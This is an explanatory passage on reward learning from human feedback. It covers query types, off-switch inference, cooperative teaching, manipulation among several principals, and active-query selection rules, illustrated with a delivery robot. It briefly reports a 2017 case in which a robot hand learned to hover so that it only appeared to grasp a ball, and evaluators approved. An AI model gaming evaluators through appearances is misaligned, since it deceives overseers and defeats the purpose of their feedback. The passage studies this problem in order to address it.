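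A small grid with a rug and a goal illustrates how the kinds of answers differ. A demonstration that goes around the rug to the goal is evidence that the rug is bad and the goal is good, since many of the alternative paths never reach the goal. A choice between two paths that both end at the goal is evidence only about the rug. The same is true of a correction, because every corrected path still ends at the goal.

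A correction responds to something the agent has done or proposed. In the physical version, a person pushes a robot arm, and the grounding function smoothly bends the rest of the planned motion to fit the push. The agent can treat the result as the best adjustment available or, more cautiously, only as better than its own plan. The cautious reading is often right when the choice is between roads. If the robot proposes the slow road and the owner says "fast would be better", the owner may not have thought about the new road.

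When the principal takes over the controls, the agent can learn from both the decision to intervene and what the principal does next, which it can treat as a demonstration. The simplest intervention is to switch the agent off. Suppose the robot sets off down the fast road and the owner can stop it, which makes the trip worth 0. With β = 0.5, an owner who values speed (A) would stop it less than 1% of the time, and one who values quiet (B) about 27% of the time. If the owner switches the robot off, it should raise the probability of B from 50% to about 98%. If the owner leaves it running, the probability of A rises only to 58%, since even an owner who likes quiet would rather have a noisy delivery than none.

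The agent can infer too much from the owner's silence. Suppose the owner could instead steer the robot to the slow road, but the effort of doing so lowers their payoff by 2. If the owner does nothing, the robot's probability for A should rise to 78%. A robot that ignores the effort will calculate 88%. If the owner isn't watching, their silence is not evidence about A, and the probability should stay the same.

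An instruction such as "keep off the slow road" fits both other roads, so under hypothesis A it is worth the average of 10 and 12. The formula's sum also includes the instructions that the person could have given but did not, which helps the agent avoid foolish readings. A robot that stands still obeys "Do not go into the water", but, as Jeon and colleagues point out, a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so. Using the formula requires knowing which behaviours fit which words, and this is often the hardest part.

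Watkins, Darrell and colleagues (2022), in *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation*, trained agents to understand advice before using it. In the *grounding* phase, the agent practises simple tasks and receives rewards for following advice such as "go north". It then uses the advice it understands to learn other kinds, such as waypoints on a map or subgoals in words. A coach guides the agent through new tasks, and the agent clones its own successful runs until it no longer needs the coach. The agent never infers a reward and has no model of the coach, so the method is a form of copying, with advice about subgoals in place of single actions.

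In simulated mazes, the best kind of advice (a waypoint relative to the agent's position) needed about an eighth as much supervision as full demonstrations, and less than a twentieth as much as reinforcement learning with frequent rewards. These figures include the supervision used to teach the agent what the advice meant, spread over four test mazes. But Watkins and colleagues counted one waypoint, one demonstrated action and one reward as equal, which they admit is unrealistic. In tests with human coaches, with only two or three samples per condition, half an hour of waypoints in a grid world of rooms and doors gave slightly lower and more variable success than half an hour of demonstrations. The agent could also learn the wrong meaning for a piece of advice. If "open the door" always comes when there is a door in front of the agent, it may learn to respond to the door instead of the advice.

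A choice between two behaviours requires the least imagination from the principal, since both options are in front of them, but it gives the agent at most one bit of information. The agent shouldn't treat approval as a reward signal, even though approval looks just as simple as a choice. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people praised or punished an agent according to how it did relative to their expectations. Suppose the robot takes the slow road and the owner approves. The probability of B rises to 88% if the owner had expected the fast road, but stays at 50% if they had expected the slow one. As an agent improves and its principal comes to expect more, the same behaviour may earn less approval.

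An agent can combine different kinds of answer by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate β for each kind, if the answers are independent given the reward. In the small environments that Jeon and colleagues tried, demonstrations were the most informative when the agent knew little, and comparisons became more informative later. The kind of answer the principal chooses can also be evidence. An owner who could have corrected the route but pressed the off switch instead presumably thought a correction would not be enough.

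### Doing, advising and approving

An owner who values quiet can give three different answers to "What would you do?", "What should I do?" and "Was that good?", even though the questions seem to ask for the same information.

On foot, this owner would take the fast road, because it is shorter and a person walking disturbs nobody. They would advise the robot to take the slow road, because the robot rattles. After the trip, the owner sees only the parcel's arrival time, so they are happiest with the new road, which is the quickest but passes the most houses. A robot that does what the owner would do earns 2, one that follows the advice earns 6, and one that seeks approval earns 0.

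The remotely steered machine that Cohn and colleagues studied avoids part of this problem, because what the machine should do is nearly the same as what the operator would do. The two differ more as the agent's body, speed or skill becomes less like the principal's. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Hadfield-Menell gave the example of a robot that watches someone's morning routine. If the robot infers the person's reward and adopts it as its own, it washes its face and tries to drink coffee. A helpful robot would have the coffee ready while the person washed their face.

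Advice also depends on what the principal expects the agent to do afterwards. An ordinary Q-value measures how good an action is if the agent acts well from the next step on. If the owner thinks the robot will get lost where the fast road ends, they may recommend the slow road despite wanting speed. A robot that uses ordinary Q-values will take this advice as evidence that the owner wants quiet.

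### Assumptions about the principal

All these likelihoods assume that the principal knows the situation and what each option will lead to, makes errors at a rate the agent knows, has stable preferences, and answers honestly. The effects of a wrong β, and of roadworks that only the owner knows about, came up earlier. Roadworks that only the robot knows about lead to different errors.

The roadworks lower the value of the fast road by 6, to 4 under hypothesis A and −4 under B. The owner, who hasn't heard about them, says "fast". A robot that copies the owner's recommendation drives into the roadworks. A robot that infers rewards and knows the owner hasn't heard raises the probability of A to the usual 88% and takes the slow road, which is worth 6, compared with about 3 for the fast one. If it instead assumes the owner knows about the roadworks, it concludes that they must want speed badly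 and raises the probability of A to 98%. It still takes the slow road today, but when the roadworks are gone it will be too confident in A and less likely to ask again.

The robot adapts slowly when the owner's preferences change. If the owner gives twenty answers while they value speed, then has a baby and starts to value quiet, the robot will need about twenty more answers on average to get back to even odds. Until then it will treat most of the new answers as slips. It could give old answers less weight, but then it would also learn more slowly about an owner who had not changed.

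Jeon and colleagues warn that if an agent adapts its reward using a wrong model of the person, it could end up with a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

### What the principal believes happened

The owner approved of the noisy trip because they had a false belief about what the robot had done, not because they were careless or dishonest. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes that the agent model such beliefs and attribute feedback to the behaviour the person thinks they saw.

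In a 2017 experiment, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but from the camera's angle it seemed to be holding it, and the evaluators approved. Ordinary training then rewards the hand for hovering in front of the ball. An agent that knew the evaluators believed it was holding the ball could infer that they wanted it to grasp the ball, and learn to do that.

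In this model, each behaviour has different amounts of several features, and the person likes or dislikes each feature to some degree. The behaviour's true value is the sum, over the features, of the amount present times how much the person likes it. The person's rating is the same sum, but with the amounts they believe are present. If the agent knows the features and the person's beliefs, it can use the ratings to infer how much the person likes each feature, and then calculate the true value of any behaviour.

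Some ambiguity about what the person likes may remain. Lang and Forré show that it consists of exactly those changes to the person's likes that would alter the true value of some behaviour but leave every rating the same. For example, if the owner believes that all trips are quiet, no rating can reveal how much they dislike noise. The ambiguity disappears if the person's beliefs about the examples are varied enough to reconstruct the true features of every possible behaviour.

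One of their examples concerns a person who rates computer code for security holes, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The person sees four pieces of code, one of which has a security hole that they miss. Their ratings are then compatible with any attitude to security holes, including liking them. Adding a fifth piece of code, with a hole that the person notices, is enough to determine their attitude, even though they still miss the first hole. Similarly, a single complaint from a neighbour could make it possible to learn how the delivery robot's owner feels about noise, if the owner then rated that trip knowing that it had been noisy.

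This solution requires the agent to know what the person noticed and what they missed. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify a person's beliefs precisely, or even list the features they think in. They prove that a broader model is enough if it can represent everything the true model can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal representations of large AI models, but their paper is theoretical and they do not test the idea.

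### Principals who teach

A principal who knows that the agent is learning may answer differently from one who thinks nobody is watching. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the first case as a game between a human and a robot. Both see the state of the world and each other's actions, and both receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which only the human knows, though both know how likely its possible values are. Because they share the reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot to learn.

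In the apprenticeship version, the human acts while the robot learns, and then the robot acts alone. In one example, a person needs paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so that she slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. A robot that assumes she is doing what is best for her concludes that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples. These are worth 45.9 to her, but 50 of each would have been worth 50. She would therefore advise the robot to do something different from what she would do herself, although neither of them has made a mistake.

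If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. For any θ, two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), while one of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51. The second plan is better when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446, and by symmetry it beats making only paperclips when θ is below 51/92, or about 0.554. Between those values she should make one of each, whereas someone acting only for immediate reward would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5. The robot may wrongly conclude that θ is exactly 0.5, but the error is harmless because 50 of each is its best choice anywhere in that range.

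Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the same idea on a grid where some areas are more valuable than others. A simulated human steers a path while the robot watches, and then the robot starts from a random place and acts alone. The robot infers the reward with maximum-entropy IRL, which uses the same likelihood for demonstrations as the table above. In one condition the human collects as much reward as possible. In the other, the human chooses a path τ that maximises

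φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here θ is the list of true weights, φ(τ) lists the features the path collects, and φ_θ lists the features the robot would expect, on average, from someone with those weights. The constant η sets how much reward the human will give up to be understood.

In the paper's illustrated example, the reward-maximising human goes straight to the best area and stays there, so the robot learns where that area is and little else. The teaching human visits both valuable areas. Over 500 randomly drawn sets of weights, with either 3 or 10 features, teaching led to lower regret for the robot and a more accurate estimate of the reward. The differences were statistically very clear (F above 962 and p below 0.0001 on all three measures), but these statistics indicate how reliable the differences are, not how large.

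The robot's assumption about errors mattered here too. The human teacher did best when the robot assumed a moderate amount of error. A robot that assumes perfection is harder to teach, because many different rewards would lead a perfect teacher to exactly the same path.

The simulated human knew exactly how the robot would interpret each path. A real owner would have to guess, and Hadfield-Menell told Filan that people's limited ability to convey their goals is probably one of the main obstacles to this kind of communication. Still, the paper advises designers to expect experienced users to teach. This advice probably applies even more to action queries than to demonstrations, because a person who answers a question knows the answer will be used.

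### Several principals

A principal who shares the robot's reward has no reason to mislead it. That changes when the robot works for several people who want different things.

Suppose two neighbours share the delivery robot. One wants it to take the fast road on 60% of trips and the other on 20%. The robot matches the average of their demonstrations, so if both are honest it takes the fast road on 40% of trips. But if the first neighbour demonstrates the fast road every time, the average rises to 60%, the share that neighbour wants. The second neighbour can respond by never taking it, and the robot then settles on 50%, with neither neighbour demonstrating what they actually want.

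Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, use a theorem from voting theory to show that combining the demonstrations differently would not remove the problem. They treat each demonstration as a ballot and the robot's behaviour as the result of the election. A voting rule is *straightforward* if every voter has a strategy that is best for them whatever the others do. Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that if the rule involves no chance and people may have any preferences, the only straightforward rules are those in which one person decides and those with only two possible outcomes. In 1978 he extended the result to rules that involve chance, where the straightforward ones are lotteries over rules of much the same two kinds.

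The robot has finitely many possible paths, so the theorem applies to any method of learning from several people's demonstrations. If a method takes everyone's demonstrations into account and allows more than two outcomes, a person's best demonstration will sometimes depend on what the others do. The result assumes that people care much more about what the robot does later than about the demonstration itself.

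Fickinger and colleagues looked for a case in which a person gains by giving a misleading demonstration, using a 5 × 6 grid with three features and paths of 40 steps. The robot pooled two people's demonstrations and inferred a single reward from them with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The second person's weights on the features were 0.9, 1 and 0. When the first person cared only about the first feature, the second did best by demonstrating honestly. When the first person cared only about the third feature, which was worth nothing to the second, a program found a misleading path that served the second person better than the honest one.

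A follow-up also titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) showed that such a path is easy to find. For this type of robot, the manipulator works out what to demonstrate by multiplying the features they want the robot to collect by the number of people, then subtracting what everyone else has demonstrated. For the first neighbour, this was 2 × 60% − 20% = 100%. On a grid, a computer can find a path close to this target in polynomial time, so computational difficulty does not protect the robot from manipulation.

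The follow-up paper suggests making demonstrations matter to the people who give them. If the neighbours make real deliveries while the robot watches, they lose something by taking a misleading route. Let w be the weight a person puts on their own demonstration relative to the robot's later behaviour. For a single decision with whole-number rewards between 0 and M, a person loses at least w and gains at most M by choosing dishonestly, so honesty is best whenever w is greater than M. Smaller weights also help. In a vote between three options by three people, with ties broken at random, a third of all possible preferences gave the voter a reason to vote strategically when w was 0, and a ninth when w was 1. In the grid experiment, the second person became honest when w was above about 100, and the two people's combined reward from the robot's behaviour rose significantly.

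This is a problem for action queries, because a person gives up nothing by answering about a junction the robot may never reach, so w is 0. The problem hardly matters with one principal, but with several, recommendations may be among the easiest kinds of answer to give dishonestly.

Even honest recommendations can miss the best compromise. Suppose one neighbour values three roads at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the other values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle road has the highest total, 0.8, but neither neighbour will name it when asked for the best road. To uncover second choices, Fickinger and colleagues propose a robot that carries out a person's choice only the first time they make it, so they must then choose their next favourite. The robot gives each road a higher score the earlier people choose it, then picks a road at random with probability proportional to its score. With M roads, the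 best possible total is at most √(M log M) times the robot's average total, up to a constant factor.

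## Choosing which situation to ask about

An owner will answer only a limited number of questions, so the robot should ask about the situations where an answer helps most. Suppose one delivery in ten also passes a second junction, where the robot can cut through a park or go around it. The robot doesn't know whether its owner minds it crossing the park, and it can't infer this from the owner's feelings about speed and quiet. The park is worth 10 or 2 with equal probability and going around is worth 6, the same values as for the two roads. The robot is as uncertain about the park as about the roads, but it faces the park choice a tenth as often.

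An agent chooses a question by scoring every state it could ask about, using a formula called an *acquisition function*. It asks about the state with the highest score, updates its posterior with the answer, and scores the states again.

Choosing which state to ask about helps only if an answer about one state is also evidence about others. Lopes and colleagues tested this on two grids. On a grid of 15 by 15 cells, where only the position of the goal was unknown, an agent that chose its questions needed about a third as many answers as one that asked about random cells. On a grid of 10 by 10 cells, where each cell had its own unrelated reward, choosing gave no apparent advantage. Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the extreme case, where every possible policy is a candidate. The agent then can't generalise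 at all and has to ask about every state.

### Where the principal's policy is most uncertain

The oldest of these rules is Active Sampling, which Lopes and colleagues introduced in 2009. For each candidate reward, the agent works out the probability that the principal's policy gives to each action in a state. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into K equal intervals and calculates μ(k), the posterior probability that the policy's probability for action a in state s falls in interval k. The score is

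H̄(s) = −(1/|A|) Σₐ Σₖ μₛₐ(k) log μₛₐ(k)

where |A| is the number of actions. The inner sum is the *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the agent is sure which interval is right and largest when all are equally likely. The score averages it over the actions.

With ten intervals, the owner's probability of naming the fast road falls in different intervals under hypothesis A (0.88) and hypothesis B (0.12). The hypotheses are equally likely, so the junction scores 1 bit.

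In a small demonstration by Lopes and colleagues, the agent had to find the peak of a curve on a line of 21 positions from −1 to 1. The principal always stepped towards the peak, which was at 0.15. The agent started with examples from both ends of the line, then asked about 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. Each answer roughly halved the range where the peak could be.

On the delivery round, however, the park also scores 1 bit, so the robot has no reason to ask about the roads first. Cohn and colleagues point out that Active Sampling does not account for how likely the agent is to reach a state, or whether a wrong action there would be catastrophic or harmless.

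Another weakness, which Bajgar and colleagues describe, is that the agent may ask about a state where it already knows the best action. Suppose the robot is certain that the owner prefers the left road at a third junction, but doesn't know whether the margin is 1 or 4. With β = 0.5, the owner would name the left road 62% of the time if the margin is 1 and 88% if it is 4. These probabilities fall in different intervals, so the junction scores 1 bit, although no answer could change what the robot does. But the problem disappears in the example that Bajgar and colleagues give, because both probabilities are so close to 1 that ten intervals would not separate them. It also disappears in the version that Cohn and colleagues used, where the policy for each candidate reward always chooses the best action.

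### Where an answer is expected to raise value most

Cohn and colleagues score a question by how much better the agent can expect to do once it has the answer. They call this *Expected Myopic Gain*:

EMG(s) = Σₐ P(a | s) × [V_new(a) − V_old(a)]

P(a | s) is the probability that the principal will name action a, averaged over the candidate rewards. V_new(a) is the value of the plan the agent would make after hearing a, and V_old(a) is the value of the plan it would have followed without hearing it. The agent calculates both values from its current state, using the posterior it would have after hearing a.

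Suppose the delivery robot plans to take the slow road, which has an expected value of 6. The owner has a 50% chance of saying "fast". That answer raises the fast road's expected value to 9.05, so the robot switches and gains 3.05. If the owner says "slow", the robot keeps to its plan and gains nothing. One answer is therefore worth 1.52 on average, which raises the robot's expected value to 7.52.

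If the robot had already planned to take the fast road, hearing "fast" would also raise its estimate of the trip to 9.05. But that answer wouldn't change its plan, so the formula gives no gain. The gain would come from hearing "slow" and switching to the slow road, and would again average 1.52.

The same calculation for the park gives a gain of only 0.15, because the robot reaches it on one delivery in ten. A robot using Expected Myopic Gain therefore asks about the roads first, even though it is equally uncertain about both junctions.

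The rule is "myopic" because it looks only one question ahead. After the owner has said "fast" once, the gain from asking about the roads again is zero. Another "fast" would confirm the robot's choice, and a "slow" would bring the odds back to even, where the two roads are equally good. Two more answers would be worth about 0.32, since two "slow" answers would change the robot's choice, but the rule leaves out this gain because it scores each question separately.

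The rule also takes a lot of computation, because the agent must compute a new plan for every possible answer to every question it considers. Ramachandran and Amir showed that planning for the mean reward is enough, so the agent has to solve only one planning problem per answer.

### Puddles and traffic

Cohn and colleagues compared Expected Myopic Gain with Active Sampling in two simulated tasks. A program played the operator in both.

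The first task was the puddle world, a grid of 21 by 21 cells in which the agent always starts from the same cell. Two regions give off reward that fades with distance. Each can be a goal, with positive reward, or a puddle, with negative reward, and its centre can be in any of 25 places, which makes 2,500 candidate reward functions. The program always gave the best action under the true reward function. The agent asked five questions, and Cohn and colleagues measured its policy loss after each, using four discount factors.

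| Discount factor | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | Expected Myopic Gain did much better throughout; Active Sampling did about as well as random questions |
| 0.9 | Expected Myopic Gain did better on the second to fourth questions |
| 0.99 | The difference shrank, and Active Sampling did better on the fourth and fifth questions |
| 0.999 | Expected Myopic Gain did better again |

Expected Myopic Gain had the lowest loss after the first question in all four cases, as expected, because no other rule can do better on average with a single question. Its later results depended on whether part of the grid mattered more than the rest. With a discount factor of 0.2, a reward five steps away keeps only 0.03% of its weight, so the agent did best by asking about cells near the start. With a factor of 0.999, the agent could expect to spend so long at the goal that the penalty for touching a puddle on the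 way became negligible, and it used its questions to map the area around the goal.

Active Sampling spread its questions more evenly in every case. At 0.99, both the route and the destination mattered, and an even spread was the better combination. Choosing the best single question each time does not guarantee the best set of five.

The second task was driving on a motorway among cars moving at random constant speeds. The agent could move left, move right or stay in its lane. It was given the penalty for driving on the shoulder, but had to infer how much the operator disliked colliding with, tailgating and trailing behind another car. There were 1,000 candidate combinations of these three weights. Because there are infinitely many traffic situations, the agent could score only a random sample of them.

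Active Sampling could score a question about 200 times faster than Expected Myopic Gain. When the agent had less than about three seconds to choose a question, it did better with Active Sampling because it could search far more situations. Extra time did not improve Active Sampling's choices, though, and Expected Myopic Gain did better when the agent had more than about three seconds. These times reflect the computers and code of 2011, so the speed ratio is more informative than the three-second threshold.

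Cohn and colleagues then combined the two rules in a hybrid method. Active Sampling ranks 16 random situations, and Expected Myopic Gain evaluates them in that order until time runs out. The hybrid matched or beat both rules at every time limit. Active Sampling quickly discards situations where the answer is nearly certain, and the slower Expected Myopic Gain identifies which of the others matter.

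They also let the agent ask a series of questions, with about two seconds to choose each one. In that time, it could score 400 situations with Active Sampling or two randomly chosen situations with Expected Myopic Gain. Scoring 400 with Active Sampling gave better results. Results were better still when the agent used Active Sampling to narrow 16 situations down to two, then scored those two with Expected Myopic Gain. This combination took only about 4% longer than scoring two random situations with Expected Myopic Gain. With twice as much time, the agent could score four situations with Expected Myopic Gain, which then did best on all but the first two questions.

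A separate comparison was less favourable to Expected Myopic Gain. Melo and Lopes used random problems with 10 states and 500 candidate rewards, and a simulated principal who answered wrongly 10% of the time. Expected Myopic Gain took many times longer than two rules based on disagreement among the candidates and identified slightly fewer of the right actions, though the differences had little effect on how well the agent performed the task. These problems had no structure, so a rule that considers consequences probably had less to exploit.

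### Where the agent could lose most

An average gain can hide a small chance of a large loss. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore score each state by how badly the agent's current policy might do from there. Their measure is the *value at risk*, a term from finance:

VaR(s) = the α-quantile of V*(s) − V^π(s)

V*(s) is the value of the best policy from state s, and V^π(s) is the value of the agent's current policy π, which is the best policy for the most probable reward. The agent's loss is V*(s) − V^π(s). To estimate the score, the agent samples many rewards from its posterior, calculates its loss under each, and sorts the results. With α = 0.95, the score is the loss that 95% of the samples do not exceed.

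Before any answers, the delivery robot has a 50% chance of losing 4 at the roads, so the junction scores 4. After one answer of "fast", the chance is 12%, still above 5%, so the score stays at 4. After two, the chance falls below 2% and the score drops to zero. This rule can therefore give the robot a reason to ask about the roads again when Expected Myopic Gain gives none. Because the score is in units of reward, it also helps in deciding when to stop asking.

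Brown and colleagues illustrate the difference between Active Sampling and value at risk with a grid of coloured cells, where each colour has an unknown reward. After one demonstration, agents using the two rules asked the same first question. The Active Sampling agent then asked about another cell beside a blue one. But every route from that side of the grid crosses blue, so knowing how bad blue is could not change the agent's route. The value-at-risk agent instead asked about a cell beside a yellow one, and it could avoid yellow.

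In larger tests on 8 by 8 grids with 48 features, choosing questions by value at risk reduced the agent's loss faster than either Active Sampling or random questions. In another test, where few cells carried reward, an agent asking at random needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations as one using value at risk to bring its worst loss below 0.01. A robot learning where to put a vase on a cluttered table used the same rule to ask about the riskiest of 50 random arrangements of the other objects. It learned to place the vase more accurately than with random questions. The demonstrations in these comparisons were simulated.

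One weakness of the value-at-risk rule is that a state's score includes losses from mistakes the agent might make later. Bajgar and colleagues give an example with two decisions. At the first, one action earns 2 and the other loses 2; at the second, the amounts are 10. The agent doesn't know which action is better at either decision. With γ = 0.9, guessing wrong both times leaves the agent 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22 worse off than guessing right, counting from the first decision, and 20 worse off counting from the second. The rule therefore picks the first decision, although an answer there can prevent a loss of only 4.

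If the task is equally likely to start at either decision, the agent's expected regret is 10.5. A reliable answer about the first decision would reduce it to 9.5, and one about the second would reduce it to 1. Bajgar and colleagues nonetheless call value at risk a strong option, and it did well in their experiments.

A related problem is that the rule scores each state as if the task began there. A possible loss of 4 at the park therefore counts as much as a possible loss of 4 at the roads, no matter how rarely the robot goes to the park.

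### Information about the agent's own mistakes

Bajgar and colleagues separate each decision from the ones that follow it. They define the *immediate regret* relative to an action a as

R(s, a) = max{0, Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, π(s))}

The regret for an action a in a given state is how much better a would be than the action the agent intends to take, assuming the agent acts perfectly from the next step on. For each state and action, the agent's choice is "correct" if this regret is zero, "approximately correct" if it is positive but below ε(1 − γ), and "not correct" otherwise, where ε is the regret the designer will accept for the whole task.

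The agent doesn't know which labels are right, because it doesn't know the reward. Let E stand for all of them together. The agent asks the question whose answer it expects to be most informative about E:

PAC-EIG(s) = I(answer; E | s)

The *mutual information* I is the average amount by which the answer will reduce the entropy of the labels. "EIG" stands for expected information gain, and "PAC" for *probably approximately correct*, the standard the agent is trying to reach. A policy meets it if, under the agent's posterior, the probability that the policy's regret is at most ε is at least 1 − δ.

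Before any answers, a question about the roads is worth 0.47 bits. After one answer of "fast", a second question is worth 0.21 bits, so the robot still has a reason to ask. At the third junction, where the left road is certainly better, the robot already knows the label, so the score is zero.

Bajgar and colleagues considered a simpler rule that seeks information about the agent's total regret, but found that it could miss an obviously useful question. Suppose the agent knows that one action is worth 0 and that the other two are worth 50 and −100, but doesn't know which of those two is which. Each of the risky actions is worth −25 on average, so the agent takes the safe one, and its regret is certain to be 50. An answer can't reveal anything more about that number, so the simpler rule scores the question zero, even though the answer could show the agent how to earn 50. Measuring regret against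 each action separately avoids this, because the agent is still unsure which of the two risky actions is better than its own.

PAC-EIG comes with a guarantee, which follows from three observations. First, if no policy yet meets the PAC standard, there must be at least one state where the agent has a real chance of making a serious mistake. Second, a Boltzmann-rational principal would answer differently in that state depending on whether the agent's choice was right or seriously wrong, so asking there yields at least some minimum amount of information. Third, the agent's initial uncertainty about the labels is finite, so it can only make such gains a limited number of times. With |S| states and |A| actions, the expected number of demonstrations is at most

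4 · log 3 · |S|² · |A|³ · (|A| − 1)⁴ / [δ · (1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²]

The bound grows with the square of the number of states and with 1/δ. It goes to infinity as β approaches zero and the answers become random.

The bound is far too high to use as a forecast. For one of the grids in the experiments, with 100 states, 5 actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9, and both ε and δ set to 0.1, the formula gives about nine trillion demonstrations, but a variant of the rule met the standard within 50. Bajgar and colleagues do not claim that the bound is tight. They consider it less important than the qualitative result that an agent using PAC-EIG cannot get stuck on a useless question while its policy still falls short of the standard.

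They describe this as the first such guarantee for active IRL with noisy demonstrations. Melo and Lopes had proved a bound for a narrower case in 2013. Their agent has a finite list of candidate rewards and asks about the state where the candidates' best actions differ most, with an adjustment for cases where they differ little in every state. It finds the right candidate with probability at least 1 − δ after about (1/λ) · log(N/δ) answers, where N is the number of candidates and λ depends on how noisy and informative the answers are, so doubling N adds only a fixed number of questions.

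That result assumes that each candidate has a single best action in every state, that the agent overestimates how often the principal errs, and that the candidates differ from one another in a suitably gradual way. In simulations that did not meet all these conditions, the method still needed only about 10 answers to identify the right reward among 500 in a driving task with 16,875 states. It needed about 20 in a maze with 900 states, perhaps because many candidate rewards led to the same behaviour in most of the maze.

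### The question that never stops looking useful

Agents can also choose badly by confusing an unpredictable answer with an informative one. In 2023, Kweon, Hwang and Park proposed a rule for choosing where a full demonstration should start, which adds up the entropy of the principal's next action along the expected path. Bajgar and colleagues showed that this rule can stop an agent from learning anything.

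Their example is a grid with a goal, three kinds of obstacle whose penalties the agent has to learn, and a "jail" cell that nobody can leave. In the jail, all five actions have the same result, so a Boltzmann-rational principal picks among them at random, which makes its answer as unpredictable as possible. The agent therefore asks for a demonstration that starts in the jail, learns nothing from it, and asks again because the next answer is just as unpredictable. In the experiment, it did this at every step. Agents using PAC-EIG or a similar rule for learning the reward found the best policy within 10 demonstrations on all 16 versions of the grid.

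Active Sampling avoids this problem because it measures uncertainty about the probability of each action rather than about which action the principal will name. In the jail, every candidate reward gives each action a probability of one fifth, so the entropy is zero.

### Learning the reward or learning what to do

A question that improves the agent's knowledge of the reward may not improve its policy. At the third junction, where the owner prefers the left road by either 1 or 4, an answer gives about 0.07 bits of information about the reward. The robot takes the left road either way, so the answer would not help with its present deliveries. But if the council might put a toll of 2 on that road, the robot would have a reason to ask.

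Bajgar and colleagues therefore propose a second rule, Reward-EIG, for cases where the reward itself is the goal, such as a study of what motivates mice in a maze:

Reward-EIG(s) = I(answer; r | s)

An agent using this rule might keep asking how bad lava is after it has learned to avoid lava. PAC-EIG would assign no value to that information unless it affected one of the agent's choices.

The difference between the two aims was clearest on a 10 by 10 grid with a separate unknown reward in each cell. The agent could start in only two of the cells, so much of the grid was irrelevant to the task. A variant of PAC-EIG did best. It multiplies the regret in each state by how often the agent expects to visit that state, with later visits discounted. An agent using this variant reached zero regret by the 50th answer, while agents using Reward-EIG and value at risk still had some regret. Plain PAC-EIG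 did about as well as those two rules, so the weighting seems to explain the improvement.

The weighting does not solve every such problem. On the delivery round, it reduces the possible regret at the park from 4 to 0.4. If the robot's threshold for "approximately correct" is 1, a wrong choice there now counts as "approximately correct" instead of "not correct". But the robot is as unsure as before whether its choice is "correct", so the park still scores 0.47 bits, the same as the roads. Expected Myopic Gain distinguishes the two because it measures the size of the benefit directly, but Bajgar and colleagues did not include it in their tests. They found that predicting what an agent would do after each possible answer took too much computation, since it meant repeating the Bayesian inference every time.

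On an 8-by-8 grid where the task could start in any cell, the choice of aim hardly mattered. Agents using the reward-based and regret-based rules did about equally well at learning the reward and acting on it, and those using value at risk did roughly as well. Because the agent could start anywhere, it needed to know what to do everywhere, and most of what it learned about the reward helped it choose an action somewhere.

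## Deciding whether an answer is worth its cost

A rule for choosing questions always ranks one of them first, even when none is worth the principal's time. To decide when to stop asking, the agent has to compare the expected gain from an answer with the value of the time the principal would spend giving it. The simplest rule looks only one question ahead. The agent asks the question if the expected gain from that single answer exceeds the value of the principal's time, and otherwise it acts.

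Suppose each answer costs the delivery robot's owner 0.1, in the same units as the values of the roads. Before any answers, the Expected Myopic Gain of asking about the roads is 1.52, so the robot asks. The owner says "fast". The robot is now 88% sure of hypothesis A (the owner values speed) and plans to take the fast road.

No single further answer could improve on that plan, so one more question is worth exactly 0, and under the one-step rule the robot stops asking.

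Yet two more questions together are worth about 0.32 before subtracting their cost. The probability that the owner says "slow" both times is 0.88 × 0.12² + 0.12 × 0.88², or about 0.105. The robot would then be 88% sure that the owner values quiet, and the slow road would be worth 3.05 more than the fast one, so the expected gain is 0.105 × 3.05, or about 0.32. The robot can stop if the next answer is "fast", so it needs the second answer only 21% of the time. It therefore asks 1.21 questions on average, and its expected gain after subtracting their cost is about 0.2.

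This calculation assumes that the answers are independent given the reward. If the owner would only repeat a mistake, asking again is worth nothing.

Since a "fast" answer and a "slow" answer cancel out, the best plan is to keep asking until one road is far enough ahead. The lead required depends on the price of an answer.

| Price of one answer | Ask until one road leads by | Average number of answers | Average regret afterwards |
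|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1.52 | Don't ask | 0 | 2 |
| 0.26 to 1.52 | 1 answer | 1 | 0.48 |
| 0.045 to 0.26 | 2 answers | 2.5 | 0.07 |
| 0.006 to 0.045 | 3 answers | 3.9 | 0.01 |

Under the one-step rule, the robot asks exactly one question whenever the cost of a question is below 1.52. With a correct model, it never asks when acting at once would be better, but it can stop asking too early.

The table covers a single trip. If the owner's preference will hold for 100 trips, each answer can improve all of them. A penalty of 0.1 per answer is then only 0.001 per trip, and the robot should ask until one road leads by four answers. An agent therefore has the most reason to ask at the start, when it has many decisions ahead.

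Looking several questions ahead soon becomes impractical. With 20 junctions to ask about and two possible answers at each, there are 40 combinations of question and answer for the next step, 1,600 for the next two and 64,000 for the next three. The calculation also needs a prior over rewards and a value for β, while several other methods need neither.

### Asking when a prediction might be wrong

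Chernova and Veloso (2009) described an agent that learns to predict the principal's action in each state. It asks for help when its confidence in a prediction falls below a threshold or when the state is unlike any it has seen.

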